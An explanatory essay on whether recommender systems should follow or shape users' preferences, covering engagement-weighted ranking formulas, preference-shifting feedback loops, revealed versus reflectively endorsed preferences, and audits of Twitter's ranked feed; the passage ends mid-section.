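# Should recommender systems follow people's interests or shape them? Self-determination, changing preferences and how to measure user agency

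## How a recommender learns what people want, and why the question arises

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items, such as videos, posts, songs or products, for a particular user. Billions of people use recommenders, which order the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, the YouTube home page, and the suggestions on Netflix and Spotify. Their purpose is usually described as helping people find things that interest them when there is far more on offer than anyone could look through. On this view, users already have interests, and the software's job is to find out what they are.

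What people watch and read can also change what they later want. If it does, designers can either treat a user's preferences as fixed and follow them, or treat them as changeable, in which case someone has to say who may change them and how. "Preference" here means a person's ranking of some things above others. This definition doesn't specify whether the evidence for the ranking comes from behaviour, words or reflection, and much of the dispute depends on which of these is used.

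### How a feed is built

Platforms keep most of their code secret, but *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes a common four-stage design, pieced together from company posts, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents.

Automated moderation first removes items that break the law or the platform's own rules, typically the same items for every user. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining items, often millions, to about 500 that might interest this user, though the number varies. According to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*, YouTube narrows billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) count about 1,700 posts that X gathers at this stage. Because the pool is so large, candidate generation relies on fast, rough methods. An item dropped here never reaches the feed, so the user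 cannot show an interest in it there.

The third stage, ranking, puts the candidates in order. For each one, machine-learning models estimate how likely this user is to like it, comment on it, share it, linger over it and so on. The collective name for such actions is engagement, and the models learn to predict it from records of past engagement. The platform multiplies each probability p by a weight w and adds up the results:

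score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

X (2026) lists fifteen predicted actions in the documentation for its May 2026 code release, including replying, following the author and dwelling on the post. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. Platforms commonly add terms unrelated to engagement, such as a penalty for probable clickbait. Thorburn and colleagues stress that no real platform ranks by engagement alone.

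In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) distinguish the formula's probabilities, which are forecasts that can be right or wrong, from its weights, which reflect the platform's judgement of what each action is worth. In the code X released in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. In August 2026, X published weights that set a reply at 5.

An invented example shows how the weights can change the ranking. Suppose one post has a 2% chance of getting a reply from the user, a 1% chance of a repost and a 10% chance of a like, while another has chances of 0.4%, 5% and 30%. If a reply has a weight of 13.5, the first post scores 0.33 and the second about 0.25. If the reply weight drops to 5 and the other two weights stay the same, the scores are 0.16 and 0.22. The second post now ranks higher, although the user and the predicted probabilities haven't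 changed.

Re-ranking, the last stage, adjusts the list as a whole. X, for example, adds variety by lowering the scores of further posts by an author who already appears in the list. Variety may also benefit the platform. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) points out that a monotonous feed may engage people more in the short term but undermine their engagement over the long term.

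Companies also use engagement to judge changes to the software. According to the *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), a new source of candidates that went live on TikTok raised engagement with the kind of content it supplied by 4.15% and overall engagement by 0.01%. Outsiders can check only part of this, even when a company publishes code. In X's 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X left out. The components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

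### The feedback loop

A system that learns from engagement and then selects what people can engage with forms a circle. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, set it out in four symbols. Time runs in steps, and at each step t there are:

- μₜ, the user's interest, which gives every item a number: large if the item interests the user, negative if it does not
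- aₜ, the items the system shows
- cₜ, the feedback the user gives, such as clicks
- θₜ, the system's internal model, which it used to pick aₜ

The user's interest shapes the feedback. The system uses that feedback, the items shown and the old model to produce a new model, θₜ₊₁, which picks the next items. Traditional work on recommenders treats the user's interest as something the system measures but doesn't change. Jiang and colleagues add the possibility that the user's next interest, μₜ₊₁, depends on the current interest (μₜ), the feedback (cₜ) and the items shown (aₜ).

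"Just follow the user" is ambiguous because a recommender can change what the user wants. Designers therefore have to choose which interests the system should follow, as well as measure them well. It could follow the interests the user had before the first recommendation, the interests they have now, after thousands of recommendations, or the interests they would have had with a different recommender or none. Present interests are the easiest to estimate, but the system may have partly caused them. A preference shift is any change over time in what a user wants, whatever the cause, and the induced shift is the part that the recommender caused.

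Jiang and colleagues then asked when interests become extreme. They call a user's interest degenerate if its distance from the starting point, μ₀, grows without limit. In their simulation, a click moved the user's interest in an item by a small step specific to that item, and a pass moved it by the same amount in the opposite direction. They tried five recommenders, each showing five items at a time. Under four of them, both the items served and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items with the strongest reinforcement. The fifth picked items at random, and interests still drifted, but slowly. Interests drifted fastest under the two recommenders with perfect information, one about the user's current interests and the other about how quickly each interest would grow.

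So in this model, a system that tracks a user's interests more accurately also changes them faster. This finding depends on the researchers' assumption that interest reinforces itself. Under that assumption, interest in any item shown often enough reaches an extreme, and the recommender affects only how quickly this happens. The researchers did not measure this effect in people, so experiments are needed to determine how much real feeds change preferences.

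### One viewer, three kinds of preference

A second difficulty would remain even without the arrow. The system never observes μₜ, so it has to infer it from clicks and viewing times.

A viewer might spend most evenings watching celebrity gossip clips but, when asked what she would like in her feed, say she prefers documentaries. She may also wish she liked documentaries more than she does. Her viewing is evidence of a revealed preference, one that an observer infers from what a person does. Her answer is a stated preference, one that a person reports when asked. Her wish is a second-order desire, a desire about her own desires, which is an idea the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made familiar.

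Her answer and her wish both favour documentaries, but they are satisfied differently. A feed full of documentaries tonight would give her what she says she prefers, while her wish would come true only if she changed. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, use a wider term, meta-preference, for preferences about one's preferences, and add that people also care how their preferences come about. The viewer might be glad to acquire a taste for documentaries from a series she chose to try, but resent the same taste if she learned that a platform had instilled it without telling her. Below, "meta-preference" covers both concerns.

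Some real viewers behave somewhat like her. In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) studied 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian DVD-by-post rental company, over four months of 2006. Customers listed the films they wanted in advance and could keep them as long as they liked. They kept films that people feel they should watch, such as documentaries, longer than action films. They were also slightly more likely to return two films in the reverse of the order they rented them if they had rented the worthier one first (a 1.3% increase from a baseline of 12%). The delay shrank as customers gained experience, which suggests that some of them had noticed their own tendency to put off the worthier films.

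On a social feed, the gap between what keeps people engaged and what they say they want can vary with the type of content. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a February 2023 study of 806 Twitter users. They saw the top ten tweets from the platform's engagement ranking and the ten latest from accounts they followed, and were asked which kinds they wanted to see. Users rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent political ones. Twitter's internal tests had found that the ranked feed led people to spend more time on the platform, so for political content, at least, time spent was a poor guide to what people said they wanted.

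Twitter has since become X and rebuilt its ranking, but newer work has found the gap again. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), American social media users aged 19 to 24 spent one minute with a mock feed of eight posts. They then divided ten coins among similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave most of their coins to posts from reliable sources, but their clicks did not favor those sources. The researchers had excluded people without a gap, so the final group of 20 cannot show how common the gap is.

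### Preferences that form along the way

The viewer may not have three finished rankings in her head for the designer to choose from. Psychologists have long doubted that preferences are that settled. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects the evidence, which suggests three complications.

People have preferences at several levels at once: passing wants, practical goals, commitments to being a certain kind of person, and general values. These can conflict. The viewer is not confused if she wants gossip because she is tired and documentaries because she thinks of herself as a curious person.

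Preferences also change with age. Adolescents give more weight to novelty and peer approval, while older people care more about meaningful relationships. Over much shorter periods, hunger or a shortage of money pushes people toward whatever brings relief soonest.

The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for one. The preferences they express vary with whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, imagines a lawyer who becomes frustrated with her career only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in that job. She then comes to want to be a painter, a wish that the question helped create.

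Behaviour can have the same effect. Franklin and colleagues, citing 2008 work by Dan Ariely and Michael Norton, note that people often act first and acquire the matching preference afterwards. Kanwal and Tran say that choosing something changes how much a person values it mostly when the preference was already weak or uncertain. This is plausibly true of anyone who sees a new kind of clip in a feed. So the viewer's first evening of gossip may have helped form her taste for it more than it reflected a taste she already had.

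Click logs and questionnaires are therefore not neutral measures of what someone wants. The evidence supports little beyond that, and it does not imply that a feed could make a viewer want just anything. Broad values are fairly persistent across societies, and an effect of wording in a single sitting reveals little about tastes that last for years.

### Mutability and self-determination

Rakova and Chowdhury (2019), in *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, asked what the loop described by Jiang and colleagues means for a person's ability to change. They borrowed the word mutability from programming, where a program can alter the state of a mutable object after creating it. Applied to recommenders, mutability means that a person's preferences can change and that the system's record of them can change accordingly. The preferences can change while the record stays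 the same. If the viewer loses her taste for gossip in March, a record full of old clicks may keep gossip in her feed until June, and any clip she opens out of habit will add to that record. Rakova and Chowdhury point to a survey of 283 transgender people who had transitioned while active on Facebook. Some of their existing data tied them to an identity they had left behind.

Self-determination is a person's say over what they want, who they become and what they get. User agency is the narrower power to change what the system shows through one's own actions. A viewer who can bring up documentaries with a tap has some agency, but she lacks self-determination if the feed is shaping her tastes in ways she has no say in.

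Rakova and Chowdhury used the engineering concept of a supervisor to ask whether the user or the model is in charge. A supervisor sets a goal for an automatic process, watches it and steps in when it goes wrong. In one of their drawings of the feedback loop, the user supervises the model by correcting it through clicks, and in the other, the model supervises the user by influencing their interests through the items it shows. The same arrows fit both drawings, so the loop alone does not determine which of the two is in control.

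Five positions compete over what a recommender should do about this:

- It should follow what people do, because their own choices are better evidence of what they want than anyone else's opinion of what is good for them.
- It should follow what people would endorse on reflection, even where their habits point elsewhere.
- It should limit its own influence, so that people do not end up far from where they would have gone without it.
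- It should shape preferences deliberately and within limits, since it will influence them anyway and some changes are for the better.
- It should keep users able to change and to steer the system themselves, whatever they turn out to want.

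## Follow what users do

A recommender can infer people's interests from their behaviour, recommend whatever matches them, and leave questions of taste to the users. A viewer who watches celebrity gossip most evenings gets more of it. According to *Recommender Systems, Autonomy and User Engagement* (2023), companies often claim to give users what they want. In *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (2016), Ekstrand and Willemsen called this approach behaviourism and said it dominated the field, although they wanted designers to listen to users as well.

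### The case for trusting behaviour

Behavioural data is plentiful, and users provide it without extra effort. Every scroll, pause and tap leaves a record, while most people ignore most questionnaires. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) point out in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that surveys yield orders of magnitude less data.

People also misreport their habits. They forget how they spent an evening, or describe the evening they would like to have had. Asking for more documentaries takes no effort, but watching one takes an hour that the viewer could have spent on something else. Recommender designers have tended to trust what people do more than what they say. Brown, quoting the anthropologist Nick Seaver, traces this attitude to behaviourist psychology.

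There is also a moral argument, based on what economists call consumer sovereignty, the principle that people's own choices should determine what gets produced, rather than a planner's idea of what is good for them. Overriding someone's choice for their own good is paternalism. John Stuart Mill's classic argument against it in *On Liberty* (1859) is that people know their own circumstances far better than outsiders do, so outsiders who interfere will probably do so wrongly. A designer who pushes gossip down the feed because they think documentaries are worthier replaces the viewer's taste with their own. They may do this to millions of people at once, few of whom will notice.

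This argument works best when people can see their alternatives. A shopper can walk past every shelf, but a feed shows a few dozen items out of millions. The viewer chose gossip over the other items the recommender showed her, which is weaker evidence of her preferences than choosing it over everything available.

A system that follows behaviour can keep up with a change of taste by giving recent behaviour more weight. Suppose it estimates a viewer's interest in gossip with a running average in which each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day after it. Behaviour from more than a week ago then makes up slightly less than half of the estimate. With a factor of 0.99, behaviour from more than about ten weeks ago makes up the same share. The faster the system discounts old behaviour, the more easily a few days ill on the sofa can look like a new taste.

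According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of X's published code, X finds candidate posts by combining a user's recent actions with a more lasting profile. A user who starts engaging with different things should therefore start getting different candidates, even though the profile persists. But such a system follows every change in behaviour, including any that its own recommendations caused.

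### Turning behaviour into a ranking

To put this view into practice, a designer has to decide how much each kind of behaviour counts. Thorburn and colleagues illustrate the choice with a simplified formula, which Brown reproduces:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr is an estimated probability, and dwell time is how long the user looks at the item. The first four terms predict what this user will do, and the other three estimate what kind of item it is.

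In an invented example, a user could be shown either a teasing headline about a celebrity or a friend's note about a documentary. Both posts would hold the user's attention equally long, and neither comes from a fake account or a poor news source, so those terms make no difference.

| Term | Weight | Celebrity headline | Friend's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 10%, adds 0.10 | 20%, adds 0.20 |
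| Comment | 3 | 6%, adds 0.18 | 5%, adds 0.15 |
| Share | 10 | 4%, adds 0.40 | 1%, adds 0.10 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 5%, subtracts 0.50 | 1%, subtracts 0.10 |
| Total | | 0.18 | 0.35 |

The headline scores higher on engagement alone, 0.68 to 0.45. The clickbait penalty reverses the order at any weight above 5.75. A designer cannot use better predictions to decide whether the weight should be 5 or 10, because that depends on how bad it is to show someone clickbait.

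It is also unclear whose benefit a share measures, because sharing a post helps its author and the platform whether or not the user got much out of it. Thorburn and colleagues describe the score as a mixture of value to the user, the content provider, the platform and society.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that X's weights partly compensate for how rare an action is. People report posts so seldom that a predicted report would hardly affect the ranking without a very large weight, so X's weight of −234 for reports doesn't mean that one report cancels 468 likes. Thorburn and colleagues add that if a platform makes its like button bigger, people press it more readily and a like becomes weaker evidence of value. Some platforms use software to set the weights to maximise a single result, such as how many users keep coming back, and the value judgement then lies in choosing that result.

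Companies revise these judgements often. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, who follows X's code releases, lists four changes between August and early December 2026 to the weight on a predicted "not interested" response, which went from −43.2 to −55.72. X also gives a predicted reply four times its usual weight when the post comes from someone the user follows and who follows them back. Favouring conversation between friends may be sensible, but X made that choice for its users.

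So a designer who wants only to follow the user still has to decide which of the user's actions to follow. This weakens the complaint that every alternative to following users imposes the designer's taste. Some choices are still more paternalistic than others. Deciding that gossip is bad for a viewer intrudes on her more than setting one weight for shares across the whole platform.

### What a choice leaves out

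Revealed preference comes from economics, and the economist Amartya Sen challenged it in two papers in the 1970s. In the second, *Rational Fools* (1977), he argued that people sometimes act from commitment, meaning they choose something they believe is worse for themselves because they think they ought to. On a feed, someone might like every photo of a cousin's baby out of family duty, without wanting to see more baby photos.

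Brown illustrates Sen's point with a smoker lighting a cigarette. The smoker may be enjoying a well-earned reward or may feel ashamed of having bought another pack, but an observer sees the same act either way. Sen wrote that the observer needs other sources of information to tell the two apart, "including introspection and discussion".

Brown then applies the point to recommenders. A user skips one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. Brown gives six possible explanations:

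- The user enjoys videos like the second one and wants more of them.
- It caught the user's eye, but they have no preference between the two kinds.
- It caught their eye, but they think such videos are a waste of time and would rather see more like the first.
- It caught their eye, but they think both kinds are a waste of time and want something else entirely.
- The user's spouse was talking, and nobody was watching the video.
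- The user hated it, watched anyway and wants no more.

Only the first explanation gives the system a clear reason to recommend more such videos. Brown adds that pausing on a flashy clip is hardly a decision, so it is odd to treat it as a considered judgment.

A defender can answer part of this objection by replying that no platform relies on a single view. Spouses interrupt good and bad videos alike, so their interruptions should roughly cancel out over hundreds of views. A user who hated a video may also press "not interested". But if flashy clips catch someone's eye every time, the error is always in the same direction, and more data will make the system more confident that the user wants flashy clips, whether or not they do.

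### Two selves and one feed

Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of this kind of error. They start with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who goes only by the guest's behaviour will refill the bowl, although the guest may be hoping someone takes it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it might have been right.

In the model, a user goes through a feed one item at a time, and two selves share control. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to it, the user carries on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it takes into account the time that the impulsive self is likely to waste. Four quantities determine what happens:

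- p, the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness
- q, the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more
- v, the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more
- W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing with the time

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is getting something out of the feed. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each one brings a net gain of v − W. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't leave while the impulsive self is hooked. This second phase lasts for p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W in lost time. Adding the phases together gives:

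average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average value of a session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Greater moreishness lengthens the session and lowers its value. With q = 0.5, v = 3 and W = 1, for example, the formulas give:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

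Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (how strongly content tempts people to keep going) varies, sessions are longest at exactly the point where their value to the user has dropped to zero. A company that made its content more moreish and looked only at session length would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit.

Sessions can also get longer because the company finds better items, which raises v and q and makes sessions more valuable to users. The company cannot tell from session length alone why sessions got longer. The platform's only goal in the model is its users' welfare, so the problem would remain even if nobody made money from advertising.

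Moreishness isn't always bad either, since content that grips people is often more enjoyable. Kleinberg and colleagues model this by letting v rise with p. If v = 3 + 2p in the example above, the value of a session rises from 4 to a peak of 5 at p = 0.5, then falls to zero at about p = 0.88, and maximising engagement pushes p past the peak.

They also work out that the feed that maximises engagement is close to the best one for the user if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Even without moreish content, engagement can be a poor guide when some content takes longer to satisfy people while giving them less, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done.

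This is all theoretical, and some of the assumptions are contestable. One is that the user's tastes stay fixed. Kleinberg and colleagues also stipulate that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. A defender of consumer sovereignty may object that this assumes the point in dispute, since the viewer may enjoy her gossip and disapprove of it only out of snobbery.

Some behavioural evidence suggests that the conflict is real. Brown cites a 2022 paper by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who offered people limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. With no reward for it, 78% of participants set binding limits and were still using them in the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. If choices reveal preferences, the choice to set a limit counts as well as the choice to keep scrolling. The experiment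 doesn't show which items people regretted, so it offers little guidance on how a recommender should rank them.

### Penalties, surveys and retention

Defenders of the platforms say critics are attacking a system nobody runs. A group that includes people who work on Instagram's policies argues in Lawfare that recommenders also use signals such as survey responses and how recent an item is, and that companies need healthy platforms to last.

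Quality penalties deal with some of the worst cases, such as the celebrity headline. But a quality score is normally the same for every user. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) separates scores of this kind from predictions about how a particular user will respond. A quality penalty therefore won't catch a well-made, accurate gossip clip that this viewer wishes she watched less often. Penalties also depart from the principle of following the user, because someone at the company has to define quality.

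To address the individual case, a platform can survey users about whether they want to see more of a certain type of content, then train a model to predict the answer for items it hasn't asked about. Survey answers are scarce, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to check when to trust engagement. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower satisfaction, the platform should rely on engagement less. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and very moreish. A platform could also ask people how long they meant to stay, to detect cases like the example above with p = 0.75, where the user wanted two items but consumed five.

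This fixes many of the problems, but it gives up the claim that behaviour is enough. The platform now needs stated preferences to decide which behaviour to trust, and relying on them brings back the misreporting that made behaviour attractive as a measure. Experiments that compare engagement ranking with what people say they want are part of the case for following reflection.

Another signal is retention, meaning whether people keep using the service over months or years. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement*, Jonathan Stray, one of Thorburn's co-authors, says that companies rank by engagement because it is good for long-term retention, and that doing so isn't universally bad for users. Coming back next month is a more considered act than watching one more clip. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to return, so retention would fall if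 the feed became worse for users than no feed at all.

Short of that point, retention is much less informative. With p = 0.75, the user in the example keeps coming back for sessions worth 1 when the platform could have offered sessions worth 4. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a company can learn more by counting users as well as minutes. People differ in what else they could be doing, so those with the best alternatives leave first. If sessions grow longer while fewer people turn up, the content is probably moreish. This test could still miss the problem on a social network, where people may stay because their friends are there. Training a system directly on retention also creates an incentive to change users so that they return, which is a reason to limit retention's influence.

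Companies could instead look for behaviour that separates the two selves. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest inserting a pause into the feed. Users who still want more will carry on, while those who were merely hooked have a chance to leave, so many departures right after a pause suggest that the content is moreish. Autoplay does the opposite by starting the next video automatically. If it increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably the more moreish of the two. Kleinberg and colleagues caution that these inferences depend on the designer's prior assumptions about how pauses and autoplay affect people, which can't come from the data. A viewer who watches more gossip with autoplay may have been hooked, or she may always have wanted to watch several short clips in a row and disliked tapping between them.

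## Follow what users would endorse on reflection

On this view, a recommender should serve the desires a person endorses on reflection, and follow her habits only where she doesn't object to them. A viewer may know more about whether autoplay hooked her than any log can show. She can remember which evenings she was glad of and say what sort of viewer she would like to be. Supporters don't regard this approach as paternalism, because the judgement that overrides the viewer's habits is her own.

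### Wanting and wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt set out the underlying theory in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as to watch a gossip clip. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as a viewer's wish to like documentaries more. Frankfurt called it a "second-order volition" when a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of wanting to want to concentrate on one's work. A person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. A television critic, for example, might want to feel the appeal of gossip clips so that she understands their audience, without wanting to spend her evenings watching them.

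Frankfurt's best-known example involves two drug addicts who both want the drug and also want not to take it. The unwilling addict wants to act on the second desire. When he takes the drug anyway, he is like a bystander to his own action. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire he acts on. For Frankfurt, a person has free will when the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by. The unwilling addict doesn't meet this condition, and neither does the wanton. As Pomona College's course notes on the paper explain, the wanton has no second-order volition, which is a desire about which desire should move him.

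An observer would see the same act in both cases, as with Sen's smoker. A ranking trained only on clicks in effect treats every user as a wanton, because a click records which desire the user acted on, but not which one they wanted to act on.

The theory has a well-known problem. If the viewer's taste for gossip isn't fully hers because she wishes she didn't have it, we can ask whether that wish is fully hers. Perhaps she learned from snobbish parents to look down on gossip and would like to stop doing so. We can question that third desire too, and so on without end. Frankfurt's later answer was that a person ends the series by deciding to identify with a desire. Brown quotes him as saying that the person "constitutes himself" in doing so. It isn't obvious why this decision should have an authority that ordinary desires lack.

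The philosopher T. M. Scanlon points to another possibility, that a desire can belong to someone because of its role in their life or its relation to their other desires, whether or not they freely adopted it. On this account, the wish for documentaries is the viewer's own if it fits with the books she reads and the conversations she enjoys, whether or not she endorses it at ever higher levels. A recommender doesn't need a general account of what makes a desire someone's own. If the viewer has no complaint about her wish, there is no higher conflict to resolve. If she is torn at every level, she has no settled judgement for the system to follow, and it needs some other basis for choosing what to show her.

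### What a feed can teach people about themselves

Brown's account of authenticity, or being one's true self, builds on Frankfurt. One part is volitional alignment, or acting on desires that one endorses. Another is self-understanding, or knowing what those desires are or enough about oneself to form good ones. A person can do well on one and badly on the other. Brown gives the example of a frustrated lawyer. If she quit to become a painter, she would be acting on a desire she endorses, but she would still understand herself poorly if she hated working alone and had never noticed.

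Brown thinks that ranking by clicks and viewing times damages volitional alignment, but that recommenders can also improve self-understanding. Brown imagines Hao, a bisexual man in his forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties and whose attraction to men has become a minor part of his life. He notices that much of his feed is aimed at LGBTQ+ users, concludes that he behaves like a member of that community, and begins to want to explore this side of himself. Hao already knew he was attracted to men, but the feed gives him a reason to ask how much that matters to him. Brown also cites a real case, that of the BBC journalist Ellie House, who wrote in 2023 that she realised she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bi characters and Spotify offered her a playlist labelled "sapphic".

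Brown's other invented user, Farah, grew up in a conservative Muslim family and now considers herself a progressive Muslim. When her feed fills with posts for conservative Muslim women, she infers that she must behave like one, so she sees less of her relatives. But if the system chose the posts mainly because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population, she would be giving up time with her family to fight a tendency she doesn't have.

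Hao's reasoning is no more reliable than Farah's, because his feed might also reflect his address if he lives in the Castro, a San Francisco neighbourhood with a large LGBTQ+ population. He is better placed because he can check the suggestion against something he already knows about himself, while Farah can only guess why the posts appeared. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain their recommendations in more detail than "users like you enjoyed this", since Farah would need to know whether "like you" referred to her behaviour or her neighbourhood.

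Such explanations are hard to produce because these systems find their own patterns, which may not match any category people use. In 2018, Black Netflix users reported that the service seemed to be choosing films for them by race. Netflix replied that it doesn't ask users their race. Brown thinks the effect was an unintended result of predicting engagement, and notes that even engineers rarely know which categories a recommender has formed.

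In *Listening to algorithms* (2024), Casey Doyle objects to consulting algorithms about one's own mind, even when they are accurate. Doyle compares this to using predictive algorithms in criminal law, since in both cases the evidence concerns what similar people did and the person feels entitled to be an exception. Brown recounts Doyle's example of the Amazon Halo, a health band that predicted its wearer's emotions from their tone of voice. There would be something wrong with a wearer who announced that he was angry on the basis of the band's prediction. Doyle argues that this is because people have to make up their minds about what they believe, want and intend, not just discover it, and someone who leaves the answer to an algorithm is no longer doing so.

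Brown replies that Hao and House used their feeds to raise a question and then thought it through for themselves. In Brown's view, Doyle's argument applies only to people who take the algorithm's answer at face value. Brown adds that evidence about similar people can be a sensible guide to big personal decisions, such as whether to have a child, though philosophers dispute this.

The reply is convincing in Hao's case. It is weaker when a recommender predicts what a user would endorse and acts on the prediction without telling her, because she is never given a question to think about. A platform that trains a model on survey answers does this with every item it hasn't asked about. Doyle's objection is therefore a good reason to let users see and overrule such predictions.

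Brown acknowledges that asking users what they want can limit what they discover. If House's apps had played only what she requested, they would never have offered her the playlist that prompted her discovery. Brown suggests questions that can still surprise users. For example, an app could tell a user that she often engages with posts popular among a certain group and ask if she would like more of them. A question like this may partly create the preference it is meant to detect. Brown accepts that people construct some of their second-order desires, but thinks they can do it well or badly, since a desire that ignores someone's temperament is unlikely to make them happy. A designer could ask again a month later in different words and give less weight to answers that change.

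### Listening as well as watching

*Behaviorism is Not Enough* gives a moral and a practical argument for asking users what they want. The moral argument is that every recommender embeds someone's values in the measure it maximises, and users who have no say in that choice can only accept the result or stop using the system. For the practical argument, Ekstrand and Willemsen recall a 2014 conference talk by Neil Hunt of Netflix. The company's main measure was whether people watched films, and Hunt pointed out that it could not distinguish between customers who were getting value from the service and customers who were addicted to it.

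Ekstrand and Willemsen concede that recommendations based on behaviour are usually better than those based on ratings. They focus on exceptions, such as people who are trying to eat better, use less energy or change their taste in music, whose past behaviour reflects the habits or tastes they want to change.

Ekstrand and Willemsen offer two possible explanations for why a user says one thing and does another. She may not understand what she really wants, in which case the system is right to ignore what she says. Or she may be unhappy with her behaviour, in which case recommendations based on it will entrench it. Sceptics about stated preferences tend to assume the first explanation, and expect a feed based on what people say they want to be full of films nobody watches.

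A recommender could test this by starting with something easy. Ekstrand and Willemsen describe an energy-saving recommender that ranks measures by difficulty, with turning off the lights much easier than buying an efficient washing machine, and suggests ones that suit the user's ability. A video service could offer the viewer a ten-minute documentary before a three-hour one. If she keeps abandoning even the short ones, her wish is probably weak, or it is about the person she would like to be and has little to do with what she wants to watch after work.

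Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that a system also needs this information to avoid manipulating people. Suppose a recommender promotes documentaries and two viewers come to love them. One had hoped this would happen, and the other resents it. The system caused the same change in both, so measuring its causal effect cannot show which change was welcome. Ashton and Franklin sort the possible combinations of preference and meta-preference as follows:

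| | Likes the item | Dislikes the item |
|---|---|---|
| Likes having this preference | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Dislikes having this preference | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Gossip clips are a guilty pleasure for the viewer, but that alone is not a reason for a recommender to wean her off them, because people don't always want to lose their guilty pleasures. Ashton and Franklin therefore treat preferences about one's future preferences separately. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them.

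They propose that if a recommender can predict how an item would change someone's preferences, it should ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn audiences in advance. It could also show users what it has inferred about them. A user who learned that the system had classified her as a fan of 1970s musicals could correct it, and the system could then treat the musicals she had watched as an anomaly.

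Ashton and Franklin expect meta-preferences to be a steadier guide than ordinary preferences. Passing a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but it won't change their wish to be healthy. The consent proposal is more doubtful because it requires predicting how a single item will change a single person, which is much harder than predicting a click. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a system could change users' meta-preferences and so manufacture the endorsement it needs.

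Even an honest questionnaire isn't neutral. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a person could be asked to make infinitely many comparisons, so someone has to select a few, and can't do so without some idea of what is worth caring about. For example, to find out whether a person values integrity, a designer might ask about cases where telling the truth would be unkind, but only someone who already understood integrity would think of asking that. Choosing the questions therefore takes the designer's judgement, just as setting the weights does in the behavioural approach. But users can at least see a question and object to it, which they can't do with a weight inside a ranking formula.

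### How far behaviour and endorsement come apart

This would matter little if people mostly did what they endorsed. The Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, published in full in 2025, is one of the more careful attempts to find out whether they do. A browser extension collected each participant's ranked and chronological tweets while hiding the page, so participants didn't see them in advance. They then viewed the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. In these answers, participants slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall but disliked the ranked political ones.

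The audit also found that the ranked tweets expressed more anger than the latest tweets from the accounts people followed, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Participants felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets.

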